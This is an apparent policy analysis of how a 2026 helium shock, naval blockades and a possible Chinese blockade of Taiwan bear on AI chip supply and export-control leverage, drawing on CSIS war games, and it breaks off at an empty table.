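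TSMC warned in April that higher prices for chemicals and gases might hurt its profits, but said it could not yet quantify the effect. Its prepared remarks in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), on 16 July, did not mention materials. TSMC attributed the expected fall in its margin to the introduction of its new 2-nanometre process, which would take off 3 to 4 percentage points, and said its newer fabs outside Taiwan would take off another 2 to 3 points in their early years. Spreading its fabs over several countries seems to cost TSMC at least four times as much, relative to sales, as the helium shock cost GlobalFoundries, though the companies are so different that the comparison is loose.

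In the third quarter, TSMC's net profit rose 68.7% from a year earlier to a record (Euronews, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). The profit was NT$763 billion, and it was the sixth record quarter in a row (박, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, 2026). Gross margin slipped from 67.7% to 66.4%, a fall that Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to the 2-nanometre chips.

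TSMC's sales forecast is a better test of whether the helium shortage cut output than its record profit. Demand for AI chips is so strong that TSMC could probably have lost some output and still set a record. In July, more than four months into the shortage, TSMC forecast third-quarter revenue of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion. It took in $46.7 billion. If a lack of helium had kept many wafers from being finished, revenue should have come in below the forecast.

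### Why there was enough for chips

Chip production can continue as normal during a severe helium shortage if chipmakers are supplied first, because they use only about a quarter of the world's helium. Suppose the world uses 100 units a year, of which chipmakers use 25 and everyone else uses 75. Without Qatar's supply, 70 units remain. If chipmakers still get their 25, the other users have to share 45, a cut of 40%.

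Chipmakers were better placed than most buyers to get helium, largely because they could pay more. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, a supply-chain specialist at Moody's, told Petroni and Orru that chip companies have margins that let them "outbid nearly all other users". Helium is a small part of the cost of making a chip, so even tripling its price adds little to the total. Suppliers also favour important customers when they ration, and Kornbluth expected chipmakers and hospitals to be among the first supplied. Long-term contracts also helped.

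Helium was also available from North America. By Hutcheson's figures, the United States and Canada produced 46% of the world's supply in 2025, nearly twice what all chipmakers use, while Qatar produced 33%. American exports of rare gases rose sharply in the months after the war began.

Stocks covered part of the gap while trade adjusted. According to Quinn-Barabanov, the caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. In the example, that is at least 25 units against a yearly gap of 30, so the caverns alone could have replaced all of Qatar's helium for at least ten months. That is not enough for a war that continues into a second year, which may explain why prices were still climbing in October. Buyers had to use less, or other producers had to make more. New production is coming slowly. One company plans a processing plant in Wyoming, which already supplies about 20% of the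 world's helium.

Recycling also reduces how much new helium the fabs need. Hutcheson says that TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses. At those rates, a fab buys only 10 to 20 units for every 100 it uses. This lowers *u* in the formula, so a stock that would last 30 days without recycling lasts 150 days at 80% recovery and 300 days at 90%. Samsung also has a recycling system and is extending it. Hutcheson says that Samsung and SK Hynix had reported limited helium inventory, but SK Hynix told Reuters in March that it had enough and saw "almost no chance" of being affected.

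Finally, the Pacific stayed open. American helium replaced Qatar's only because container ships could sail to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan and unload there. The ships needed no escort. Chipmakers did not need Hormuz reopened as long as they could reach another producer.

The closure was harder on China, the target state, which lost helium supplies as the controlling states did but had less domestic production to fall back on than the United States. Li (2026) reported in *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist* that China was still speeding up its efforts to secure supplies in August. The shock helps compute governance slightly in the short run, because it hurt the controlling states no more than it hurt China and left Washington with more control over a gas that every advanced fab needs. But it also gave China a reason to build a reserve before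 anyone tries to use that control. Taiwan and South Korea, which now rely on American helium, may also be somewhat uneasy about Washington's control.

### If the fabs' own ports were closed

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped one producer from shipping one group of goods, and its customers could still buy from others. If ships could not reach Taiwan, a fab there would lose every input that comes by sea, whoever produced it, and could not replace those inputs by outbidding other buyers. Most of the things that protected chipmakers in 2026 would not help in that case.

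| What helped in 2026 | If Taiwan's ports were closed |
|---|---|
| American and other producers | Could not deliver |
| Ability to outbid other users | Would buy helium that could not land |
| Salt caverns in Texas and Germany | Out of reach |
| Long-term supply contracts | Suppliers would probably declare force majeure |
| Stock at the fab | Would help until it ran out |
| Recycling | Would help while the fab had power |
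| Finished chips leaving by air | Would depend on whether aircraft could still fly |

The Hormuz closure lowered *r*, the rate of new deliveries in the formula, for a few months until other suppliers raised it again. A closed port would set *r* to zero for helium, sulphuric acid and fuel at the same time. Lee warned in March that losing just a few materials could disrupt the whole process in Korean fabs.

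In a blockade, Taiwan would probably run out of natural gas before TSMC ran out of helium. A fab that recovers most of its helium could last for months on a modest stock, but it needs constant electricity, including for the recycling equipment. In April, even with every port open, Taiwan's government could promise gas for its power stations only about six weeks ahead. How long Taiwan's stored gas would last therefore matters more to its fabs than how much helium they keep.

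## What a navy can protect and what it can stop

The second condition for chip leverage is open passage to and from the controlling states. The ships that carried American helium across the Pacific in 2026 sailed without an escort. Many people credit the US Navy with keeping such routes open, and the war with Iran severely tested that belief. The Navy stopped nearly all of Iran's seaborne oil exports, but nine months into the war it had still not restored ordinary shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a few hundred miles away. Chip controls depend a good deal on a navy's ability to protect shipping and very little on its ability to stop it.

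### Control and denial

The British naval historian Julian Corbett argued in *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy* (1911) that command of the sea means control of the routes ships use. Nobody can occupy the sea as an army occupies land, so command means being able to send ships across it and keep an enemy from doing so. Corbett also thought that in most wars neither side has command most of the time. In 1974 the American admiral Stansfield Turner distinguished *sea control*, the ability to use a stretch of sea, usually for a limited period, from *sea denial*, the ability to stop others from using it. Turner likened denial to guerrilla warfare, because the attacker chooses the time and place and then withdraws.

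Stopping shipping is cheaper than protecting it because the defender has to succeed almost every time. If an attacker launches 20 drones a week and the escorts shoot down 19, about 50 still get through each year. In the Red Sea, American destroyers fired interceptors that cost around $2 million each at drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars at most. At those prices, 20 drones cost the attacker less than $1 million, and firing one interceptor at each costs the defender about $40 million.

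Mines are even cheaper. Iran reportedly mined the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026 and then lost track of the mines. CNAS's *Mined and Blockaded* (2026) concluded in April that no single country could reopen the strait soon enough to be useful. In late August, more than five months after the first reports of mines, American officials announced that the main shipping lanes were clear.

Denying the sea to others doesn't let a country use it, though. Iran could keep other countries' tankers out of the strait but could not get its own past the US Navy.

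### What the law allows

A state can interfere with shipping in several ways, which differ in what the state claims to be doing and in who does it.

| Measure | Legal claim | Usual enforcer | What a merchant ship faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Wartime closure of an enemy's coast | Navy | Capture, or attack if it resists |
| Contraband search | Wartime right to keep military goods from an enemy | Navy | A search, and loss of the cargo |
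| Quarantine | Customs or safety law | Coast guard | Inspections, fines, loss of market access |
| Exclusion zone | Warning that ships or aircraft in an area may come under attack | Navy and air force | Danger inside the area |
| Harassment | Often none, or a vague claim of jurisdiction | Coast guard, fishing militia | Radio demands, shadowing, delay |

The labels "quarantine" and "blockade" can mislead, as in 1962, when the United States called its naval ring around Cuba a "quarantine" to avoid the word "blockade". CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* distinguishes a quarantine, which law enforcement agencies lead, from a blockade, which the military leads. Harassment can stop short of either. Chinese coast guard ships east of Taiwan have hailed merchant vessels and demanded navigation data without declaring anything, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Quasi-Quarantine Operations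 Held East of Taiwan*.

Blockade has the most developed rules. The 1856 Declaration of Paris required "a force sufficient really to prevent access" to the enemy's coast, which ruled out blockades that existed only on paper. Duke University's *Global Blockades and Unlimited Contraband Lists under the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026) points out that the declaration did not specify how far from the coast the force could be. Most of the other rules come from the San Remo Manual of 1994, a non-binding restatement of the law by experts that Frostad (2018), in *Naval Blockade*, thinks "leaves something to be desired".

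*A Blockade by the Book* (Rogiers, 2026) applies these rules to the American blockade of Iran. The blockading state must announce the blockade, make it effective, and enforce it equally against ships of every flag. It must not aim to starve civilians or cut off neutral ports. President Trump's first announcement, on 12 April, described a blockade of the whole strait, which would have closed the Gulf ports of six neutral countries. Within a day the US military command for the region, CENTCOM, had narrowed it to ships using Iranian ports. Rogiers thinks this change made the operation lawful.

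In peacetime a warship can do much less. A ship in international waters answers only to the country whose flag it flies. A handbook that the U.S. Marine Corps (2022) shares with the Navy lists the main exceptions: a UN Security Council resolution, or consent from the flag state or the captain. The law of the sea also lets warships board ships suspected of piracy, slave trading or having no nationality. Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem* notes that suspected sanctions evasion is not one of those grounds for boarding.

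In peacetime, an American destroyer that met a foreign freighter carrying smuggled accelerators to China would normally need consent from the flag state or the captain to search it, and China could veto any Security Council resolution authorizing a search without consent. In a war with China, the Navy could probably seize the same chips as contraband, which Just Security defines as goods that are bound for an enemy and could be of use in armed conflict.

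### Insurance, crews and aircraft

An ordinary ship policy excludes war damage. To enter a danger area, an owner buys extra cover for a single passage, priced as a percentage of the ship's value, and the insurer can cancel at short notice. Lenders and cargo owners usually insist on cover, so a ship without it stays in port. At the start of the Hormuz crisis, gCaptain reported that transits had fallen by more than 80% although Iran had not formally declared the strait closed. Some of the mutual insurers that cover owners' liabilities had already sent 72-hour cancellation notices. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a naval body that warns merchant ships of threats, suggested that who sailed might now depend on the availability of insurance.

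London's underwriters disagreed. Their trade body said that cover was available and that ships were staying away because of safety concerns, according to the International Bar Association's *Iran’s response to US-Israeli strikes paralyses Strait of Hormuz*. Underwriters have an interest in saying so, but Mark O'Neil, who heads the ship manager Columbia Group, told Lin (2026), in *Human life concerns prevent Hormuz transits, says Columbia CEO*, that operators had stopped mainly out of concern for seafarers' lives.

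In response, Washington put together a reinsurance facility of about $20 billion, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicted that insurance and possible escorts would quickly fix shipping in the region. Riviera's *Hormuz warning ripples across global shipping chokepoints* reports that normal traffic did not return quickly. If a lack of insurance had been the main obstacle, the facility should have helped more than it did.

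The price of cover also supports the underwriters' position, at least for oil. Before the crisis, war-risk cover for a passage through Hormuz cost about 0.125% of the ship's value. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz War Risk Insurance Costs Soar to Millions per Transit* put the highest rates at 5% or more. For a $100 million tanker, a rise to 5% takes the premium from $125,000 to $5 million. Spread over two million barrels, the higher premium adds $2.50 a barrel, which a buyer can bear when oil costs $100. The premium is a heavier burden on liquefied gas, the fuel Taiwan's power stations need most, because the ship can be worth several times its cargo. On a $250 million ship carrying $50 million of gas, a 5% premium is $12.5 million, a quarter of the cargo's value.

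Crews face a risk that money doesn't cover. The risk analyst Hal Kempfer estimated in October that about 3% of vessels in the Strait of Hormuz were targeted, according to EconoTimes' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Recovers as Attacks Keep Insurance Premiums High* (2026). If each passage carries an independent 3% risk, a sailor who makes ten has a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of being on a targeted ship at least once. In March, the shipping industry gave crews the right to refuse the route.

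Air cargo can stop in much the same way. A state can close its own airspace and warn aircraft away from other airspace. The U.S. Naval War College (2013) defines maritime operational zones to include the air above the water, and Britain's exclusion zone around the Falkland Islands in 1982 applied to aircraft as well as ships. Under the US handbook, states may fire on civil aircraft only in self-defence, but airlines do not rely on that rule where missiles are flying. Insurers can also withdraw cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they gave airlines seven days' notice that they were cancelling much of their war cover.

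Airlines may also obey a demand that nobody has enforced. When China declared an air defence identification zone over much of the East China Sea in 2013, many airlines complied, including American ones. About half of the world's air freight travels in the holds of passenger planes, so chips can also lose their transport because tourists stop flying.

### The Red Sea from late 2023

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in November 2023. The number of ships using the Suez Canal, at the sea's northern end, fell from about 26,400 in 2023 to about 13,200 in 2024. War-risk premiums rose from less than 0.1% of a ship's value to between 0.7% and 1%.

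Much stronger navies responded. The United States organised an escort coalition in December 2023, and the European Union sent a naval mission two months later. American and British aircraft bombed Houthi launch sites from January 2024, and the United States ran a heavier bombing campaign from March to May 2025. Escorts shot down many drones and missiles and brought hundreds of ships through. The Houthis still sank two merchant ships within a few days in July 2025, which brought their total to four.

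In a research note quoted by S&P Global, Luca Nevola of the conflict monitor ACLED wrote that how often and how intensely the Houthis attacked appeared to have little bearing on how many ships passed through the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea. Ships had begun avoiding the area in large numbers in December 2023. The Houthis suspended their attacks in October 2025, but traffic around the Cape of Good Hope was still elevated in March 2026, according to Windward's *Iran War Maritime Intelligence Daily* (2026). A shipping line that has rebuilt its schedules around the longer route wants to be confident that the calm will last before it switches back, and naval escorts can't guarantee that.

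The closure did little harm to chipmaking because ships could sail around Africa instead. This adds roughly ten days between Asia and northern Europe, uses more fuel and ties up ships. The navies limited the number of sinkings, but the longer route kept trade going.

### Hormuz in 2026

Ships had no such detour around Hormuz. About 138 a day passed through the strait before the war, but on 9 March Windward recorded only one, an Iranian-flagged ship on its way out.

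Iran could also choose whom to let through. *Strait of Hormuz Shipping Is at Near-Total Halt, JMIC Says* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that the bulk carrier *Iron Maiden* crossed while broadcasting "CHINA OWNER", and Windward counted 36 vessels in the Gulf sending similar messages. In late March Iran formally banned ships travelling to or from the ports of the United States, Israel and their allies. Chinese ownership did not fully protect ships, since a Chinese-owned tanker was among those hit in May. Still, a selective closure is a particular problem for compute governance because it can cut off the controlling states while the target state's ships keep moving.

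The United States bombed Iranian boats and missile sites from 19 March and began escorting merchant ships on 4 May. It paused the escorts within two days and later resumed them. Hilotin, in *1,300 commercial vessels transited Strait of Hormuz since May 2026*, reports CENTCOM's count of 1,300 ships and 660 million barrels of oil. The ships equal less than ten days of prewar traffic, and the oil equals about 33 days of the prewar flow of 20 million barrels a day.

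Estimates of how much traffic has returned to the strait differ depending on whether they count ships or barrels. According to Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), satellite tracking found an average of 0.6 tankers a day in the week to 11 October, compared with about 40 before the war. Another tracker put crude exports through the strait at around 8.5 million barrels a day in early October. The largest tankers carry about two million barrels, so at least four loaded ships must have been leaving each day, most of them evidently with their transponders off. *No Lights, No Radio* (Longley, 2026) describes a captain who saw a blast ahead and had to swerve a 300-metre tanker around the ship in front.

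Naval support probably helped to restore half or more of the oil flow through the Strait of Hormuz, but it did not restore safe, scheduled shipping at normal prices. In early December, crossings by ships with visible transponders were at 6% of the prewar level, or about eight a day (EconoTimes, *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline*, 2026). The oil analyst Rory Johnston estimated that 10 to 12 million barrels a day were still getting through, with about seven attacks on ships a week (EconoTimes, *Johnston Estimates a Rolling Weekly Total of About Seven Ship Attacks*, 2026). In October, supertankers on the route from the Gulf to Asia were earning a record of nearly $1.4 million a day, and war-risk insurers were still paying for total losses (Sellers, *Hormuz sinking hands marine war underwriters another total loss as attacks surge*, 2026).

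The same navy had much more success at stopping Iran's trade. By 1 June, seven weeks into the blockade, American forces had turned back 121 ships, disabled five and seized three, according to Rogiers. That took more than 15,000 personnel, two carrier groups and over 200 aircraft and warships. The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List counted at least 26 ships that got through in the first week, a figure the Pentagon disputed. Rogiers found no reports of later breaches. The United States lifted the blockade in June under a short-lived agreement and reimposed it on 14 July. In August the head of Iran's central bank said that oil exports had effectively stopped.

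Both sides had achieved sea denial, but neither had secured sea control. Iran has not reopened the strait in exchange for relief. The first blockade may have contributed to the June agreement, but the second has lasted nearly five months without leading to another agreement.

### Whether chip controls need command of the sea

One view is that compute governance implicitly depends on American sea power. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips and import nearly all their fuel by sea. No friendly navy except America's could protect those routes against a major power. On this view, peaceful trade is evidence of American command of the sea, since rivals leave the routes alone because they expect to lose a fight over them. This claim is hard to test, because there is no attack to observe when deterrence works.

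The opposing view is that AI hardware is light enough to travel by air. A server with eight top accelerators weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes, or 17 flights of a large freighter. Even a bus-sized EUV machine travels in pieces on a few Boeing 747s. Washington can also refuse an export licence before a machine leaves the factory, so it has no need to intercept anything at sea. And AI chip sales grew enormously in the two years to the end of 2025, even though the United States failed to restore normal traffic in the Red Sea during that time.

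Each view is right about a different kind of cargo. Denying chips to China takes almost no sea power, and a navy could do little to help, because planes can carry chips around a blockade or a patrol. Seventeen flights could supply a very large training cluster, and China also has long land borders. Enforcement has to happen at factories, at customs and in foreign data centres.

Making the chips, however, depends on shipping. Fabs in East Asia rely on gas tankers for their electricity, and aircraft cannot replace those tankers, even if everything else the fabs buy or sell goes by air. The controls therefore require open approaches to a few ports in East Asia rather than command of the world's oceans.

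Hormuz gives little reason to think that the US Navy could keep those approaches open by force, since Iran disrupted the strait for nine months with a far weaker military than China's. Taiwan has ports on its open ocean coast, which helps somewhat, but its busiest ones face China. Taiwan's missiles and mines, together with American submarines, might stop an invasion fleet, but they could not bring a gas carrier safely into port. If each side denied the sea to the other, the fabs would be left without fuel, whichever side was winning.

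### A distant blockade of China

The United States could also threaten China's trade. Much of China's imported oil comes through the Strait of Malacca, between Malaysia and Indonesia. Chinese writers have discussed this dependence as the "Malacca dilemma" since 2003, when reports attributed the concern to President Hu Jintao. In a *distant blockade*, warships stop traffic at a passage like this, far from the enemy's coast and most of its missiles. The San Remo Manual allows this, and the American force that blockaded Iran also operated far out to sea.

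Sorting the ships by destination would be the hard part. Roughly 250 vessels a day use the Strait of Malacca, and many are bound for Japan, South Korea and other countries whose ports the blockade would have to leave open. By comparison, the blockade of Iran turned back, disabled or seized fewer than three ships a day. Cargo could also reach China through a neutral port. The doctrine of continuous voyage, under which a cargo's final destination counts even if it changes ships on the way, is meant for such cases. Dobashi and Sasaki (2025) warn in *PRC Uses Legal Warfare to Support Maritime Blockade Against Taiwan* that Beijing could also invoke this doctrine, along with distant blockade, to restrict access to Taiwan.

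China's oil reserve would also delay the effects of a blockade. China holds about a billion barrels and imports roughly 10 million a day by sea. The reserve would replace those imports for about 100 days if a blockade stopped all of them, or about 200 days if it stopped half. Rationing and extra deliveries by land from Russia would make the reserve last longer.

A distant blockade would add little to existing efforts to deny China chips. Fabs run on electricity, and China generates more than half of its electricity from coal, most of it from Chinese mines. An oil shortage would hit lorries, aircraft and chemical plants long before it stopped a fab. The allies already require licences for their own chips, machines and parts. A blockade would mainly help by restricting inputs that neutral countries sell to China, such as Qatari helium, though Russia could supply some by land.

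The threat of an American blockade might still deter China from closing Taiwan's ports. But a blockade is lawful only in wartime, so the United States could not use one to back up export controls without starting a war. It would also work slowly. China could probably hold out for months, while Taiwan's power stations would run short of gas much sooner.

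## What a blockade of Taiwan would do to the supply of AI chips

The third condition for chip leverage is that Taiwan's fabs keep working and delivering, because nearly all the leading AI chips pass through them. War games at CSIS suggest that if no ship could reach the island, even undamaged fabs would stop in about two months for lack of electricity. The controlling states would still own far more AI chips than China for years afterwards, but they would almost immediately lose the power to offer or refuse new chips, which most compute-governance proposals rely on.

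### Fuel, ports and airports

Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. Imported gas generates nearly half of its electricity and imported coal more than a third. Taiwan shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025, and renewables supply a little over a tenth. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of the island's electricity.

*Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), the main report on the CSIS games, puts Taiwan's reserves at 146 days of oil, 45 days of coal and only 12 days of gas. The oil reserve adds little to the power supply, because Taiwan uses only 1% of its oil to generate electricity. Gas matters most for electricity and is the hardest to store. Taiwanese rules require at least 11 days of gas in storage, rising to 14 in 2027.

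Rationing would stretch the gas a little. The reserve is about 1,000 million cubic metres, and power stations burn 397 million a week. If the government cut off the factories, shops and homes that burn gas directly, the power stations could run for about 18 days (1,000 / 397 = 2.5 weeks).

All of Taiwan's terminals for liquefied gas are on the west coast, facing China, so a gas carrier that reached the east coast safely would still have to sail round the island to unload. TSMC's main fabs are also on the western plain, and most of the island's air freight goes through one airport, Taoyuan, on the north-west coast.

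The war with Iran has already made Taiwan's government more cautious about fuel. On 27 July 2026, after the fighting spread to the Red Sea, it brought forward its planning for winter oil and gas supplies (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*). Taiwan's supplies stayed stable. Its ports were open, so it could still buy gas from other producers, as its chipmakers did with helium.

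### Gelsinger's warning and the ministry's answer

In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel until late 2024, warned that a complete cutoff of Taiwan's energy supply could hurt the world economy more than the Great Depression did. He also said that a stopped fab usually needs at least 90 days to return to normal, according to *前英特爾執行長示警台灣能源風險 經濟部：半導體供應鏈具高度韌性* (何, 2026). Gelsinger has long argued for building more chips in America, and Intel competes with TSMC, but his point about restarting fabs doesn't depend on that.

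Taiwan's economy ministry rejected the warning. It said that the island's chip supply chain had never been completely interrupted and that Taiwanese firms had sped up deliveries during past global shortages, according to CNA's *駁季辛格示警 經濟部：台灣能源及供應鏈韌性高* (2026). It also pointed to how quickly fabs had recovered from big earthquakes. After the April 2024 earthquake, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours.

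The ministry is right that TSMC is very good at repairs, but that record is weak evidence about a blockade, which Taiwan has never been through. After an earthquake, TSMC can repair its machines while power, gas and spare parts keep coming. A blockade would cut off those supplies, and a fab can't run without electricity even if its machines are intact.

### How China might close the island

China could restrict Taiwan's trade without declaring a blockade. In a 2024 study, CSIS argued that a quarantine led by China's coast guard was more feasible for China than a blockade or an invasion, and more likely in the near term. The study drew on tabletop exercises, private consultations and surveys of experts to sketch two scenarios, one targeting a single port and the other the whole island. In both, China aims to set the terms on which ships and aircraft come and go, and CSIS stresses that it could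 do so without sealing Taiwan off.

The study's findings are specialists' judgments, since no such quarantine has happened. Cancian cites a 2024 CSIS poll in which 89% of 35 Taiwanese experts and 64% of 52 American ones thought Beijing would probably use a blockade if it sought unification by force within five years. The question assumed that China had already chosen force, so these figures are not estimates of how likely a blockade is.

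Chinese forces practised a blockade of Taiwan in an October 2024 exercise, and in April 2025 they simulated attacks on ports and energy sites, particularly gas terminals. In early November 2026 China held a large exercise without announcing it. *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say* (Lee and Blanchard, 2026) quotes a senior Taiwanese security official who counted more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels at the peak, more than in "Justice Mission 2025", the last exercise that China had formally named. The ships came from China's eastern, northern and southern military commands, which the official took as a sign that China was rehearsing for a blockade and for wider operations in the western Pacific.

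China's defence ministry did not comment on the report, and Beijing has described its aircraft carrier's part in the activity as routine. Drills demonstrate a navy's abilities but are little evidence of whether its government has decided to use them. Even so, an unannounced exercise of this size shortens the warning Taiwan would get of a real operation, which could look the same at first.

### The CSIS war games

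CSIS ran 26 war games, all set in 2028. China begins each one by declaring an exclusion zone around Taiwan and ordering ships to stop at Chinese ports for inspection. Commercial ships then stay away. Cargo for Taiwan goes to Japan, where Taiwan and sometimes the United States load it onto ships they control. Those ships sail about 100 kilometres to Taiwan from Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island.

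China can act at four levels. At the lowest, its coast guard and maritime militia board and seize ships without firing. The next three are using submarines and mines, attacking ships openly at sea, and fighting a general war that includes strikes on Taiwan and on American forces elsewhere. Taiwan and the United States can also act at four levels, from keeping Taiwan's forces close to the island to American strikes on the Chinese mainland.

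In 21 of the games, the CSIS team fixed how far each side would escalate and played through 20 weeks. For each week, it worked out which merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how much electricity and industry the cargo could support. In the other five games, outside players chose how far to escalate. They included retired generals and admirals, former officials and scholars, but nobody from China.

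Before these games, the team calculated what would happen if nothing at all reached Taiwan. This is the most useful result for chips:

| Week | What runs out | Electricity, against normal | Chip plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Nothing yet | About normal, after voluntary savings | Running |
| 3 | Gas | 73% | Running |
| 9 | Coal | 24% | Stopped |
| 21 | Oil | 17% | Stopped |
| 36 | Food stocks | No further change | Stopped |

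CSIS also tested a "prepared" Taiwan with two extra weeks of fuel and strict rationing. In that case, chip output fell by half in week 12, and most of the economy shut down in week 18. In a case with no nuclear power, less coal and more gas, the same two things happened in weeks 3 and 7. Taiwan in 2026 falls between the ordinary case and the gas-heavy one, because the ordinary case assumes a working nuclear plant. Without special preparations, its fabs would probably stop in seven to nine weeks.

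Those weeks depend on how the government rations electricity. Once the coal is gone, Taiwan would have about 24% of its normal electricity, or about 18% without the nuclear plant. TSMC needs roughly 10% of the normal supply. Without the nuclear plant, keeping its fabs running would take more than half of the remaining electricity, leaving the rest for 23 million people and their hospitals, water pumps and trains. CSIS assumes that the government would put people first. In its model, chip and electronics plants lose 44% of their electricity when the island's supply falls to 40% of normal, and 92% when it falls to 20%.

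The model may also overestimate chip production because it assumes that imports wouldn't limit it, since the materials are neither heavy nor bulky and could come by air. Civilian flights would have to continue, with governments allowing them to carry hazardous chemicals and gases, or military aircraft would have to take over. Helium and many bulk chemicals normally come by sea. If the flights stopped, a fab might run out of a material it needs before the island ran out of coal.

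### What happened when the two sides fought

The games did not have winners. CSIS measured how much got through and what it cost, and left open when either government would give in. These results show how much depended on who fought:

| China's action | Response | Electricity in Taiwan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards ships | Taiwan stays near its coast | Below half by week 9 | 87% of merchant voyages failed |
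| Boards ships | Taiwan's navy and air force fight back | Low of 61%, normal by week 14 | China lost hundreds of vessels |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan fights alone | About a third by week 10 | Hundreds of merchant ships lost |
| Submarines and mines | American forces join in | 100% from week 7 | Few merchant ships lost |
| Open attacks at sea | American forces escort convoys | Low of 35%, later back to normal | More than 100 merchant ships lost |

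In a simulated blockade, a Chinese coast guard operation with no shooting cut Taiwan's electricity by more than half. China's vessels seized 89% of the ships that tried to get in during the first four weeks. When Taiwan's coast guard fired on the boarding parties, the seizure rate fell only to 73%, because China had so many vessels. Rough seas helped more ships get through, but still far too few.

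Without help, Taiwan could not cope with submarines and mines. In one game, a well-prepared Taiwan kept three quarters of its electricity but lost more than 1,000 merchant ships and had 26 left at the end. Real crews would probably have refused to sail long before then. American weapons and intelligence without American forces, as in Ukraine, raised China's submarine losses from 3 to 13 but barely increased deliveries.

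American forces were decisive in these games. Their task was easier than escorting convoys in the Second World War, because the ships had to cross only a narrow stretch of open water and American aircraft could fly from Japan. The US Navy's limited success in Hormuz is a reason to treat the results with caution. The games also relied on mobilised ships sailing under orders, whereas commercial owners in the Gulf could refuse to sail.

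Winning at sea would not have protected the chip supply either. In the convoy game described in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), electricity fell as low as 35% of normal before the convoys restored it. Under the team's rules, chip plants would have lost more than 44% of their power at that point. In the game, both sides lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and thousands of people died.

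An airlift could not keep the fabs running. CSIS estimates that meeting the population's most basic needs would take about 43,000 short tons of cargo a day, or 860 flights. The airlift would use almost all of America's large military transport planes and could succeed only if China chose not to attack them. Electricity might still fall to about 20% of normal, because aircraft can't realistically carry liquefied gas. The returning planes could carry finished chips, but few would be left by then.

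The games have clear limits as forecasts. The team used only public data, excluded nuclear weapons, assumed that Taiwan would resist, and did not model an American counter-blockade of China. It played most combinations of levels only once, so exact numbers of ships or weeks mean little. The dates on which fuel runs out are more reliable because they come from simple arithmetic on stocks and use. CSIS also found it hard to keep the fighting within a set level. In two of the five games where players could choose, it spread to American strikes on mainland China and Chinese strikes on Guam and Japan.

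### How long the chips would be missing

Chip supply would not recover as soon as the blockade ended. Suppose a total blockade lasts 20 weeks and the fabs stop at the start of week 9. They would be idle for 12 weeks and, by Gelsinger's figure, need at least another 13 to recover, so the world would lose about 25 weeks of their output. Buyers would feel this with some delay, because an advanced chip spends around three months in the fab before packaging.

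Gelsinger's 90 days is a rule of thumb from someone who has run fabs, and recovering from a long shutdown could take longer. Engineers would have to clean and retune thousands of machines that had never been off together for so long. Many half-finished wafers would be scrap. Any of the fabs' suppliers in Taiwan that had closed would have to restart too. But with several weeks' warning, TSMC could shut down in good order and protect the machines, which might shorten the recovery.

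### What it would cost the world

Estimates of the economic damage vary mainly because they describe different events. Cancian collects the best known:

| Estimate | What it assumes | World loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade without lethal force | $2 trillion, about 2% of output |
| Bloomberg, 2024 | Blockade, answered with American sanctions | $5 trillion, about 4% |
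| Bloomberg, 2024 | Chinese attack, American military intervention and sanctions | $10 trillion |
| Based on RAND, 2016 | Severe war lasting a year | Perhaps 15% |

RAND estimated losses only for the United States and China, and the CSIS team scaled up those estimates to get the world figure. For comparison, analysts estimate that the war in Ukraine has cost between 0.7% and 1.5% of world output since 2022.

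World output fell by roughly 15% in the Great Depression. Only the estimate for a long and severe war comes near that, so Gelsinger's comparison looks too strong for a blockade without a war. But the lower estimates probably understate the damage. The CSIS team notes that most economic models start from demand and handle missing supplies badly, and Rhodium called its own figure a floor. TSMC's quarterly revenue has also more than doubled since Rhodium's study came out, largely because of AI, so a halt in its production would now cause a much larger loss.

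The losses would be very uneven. Bloomberg estimated that Taiwan would lose 12% of its output in the sanctions case and 40% in the war case. If the United States fought, China would probably suffer more than anyone except Taiwan, and several times as much as the United States. South Korea and other Asian allies would be hit almost as hard as China. Those allies also enforce chip controls, and their governments would have to keep doing so while their own economies shrank.

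### An illustrative calculation of the compute lead

A simple example, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, shows how losing Taiwan would change the balance of AI chips. The controlling states hold 100 units of compute and add 50 a year, 45 of them through Taiwan. China holds 15 and adds 10 a year, making 5 at home and importing 5 from Taiwan. The controlling states therefore start with about 6.7 times as much compute as China.

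If *C* and *T* are the starting stocks, *a* and *b* the yearly additions and *t* the number of years, the lead is

(C + a × t) / (T + b × t).

After two years of open trade, the controlling states' lead over China is (100 + 100) / (15 + 20) = 5.7. If Taiwan's output disappears on the first day, the controlling states and China each add only 5 a year, and the lead after two years is (100 + 10) / (15 + 10) = 4.4.

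A lead of 4.4 is still large. Without Taiwan, the original lead of 6.7 would take a little over four years to halve. The stock of old chips slows the change, but in the long run the lead moves towards *a* / *b*, the ratio of the yearly additions, which is 5 with trade open and 1 without Taiwan.

Changing one assumption at a time gives a sense of which ones matter:

| Assumption changed | Lead after two years, trade open | Lead after two years, Taiwan lost |
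|---|---|---|
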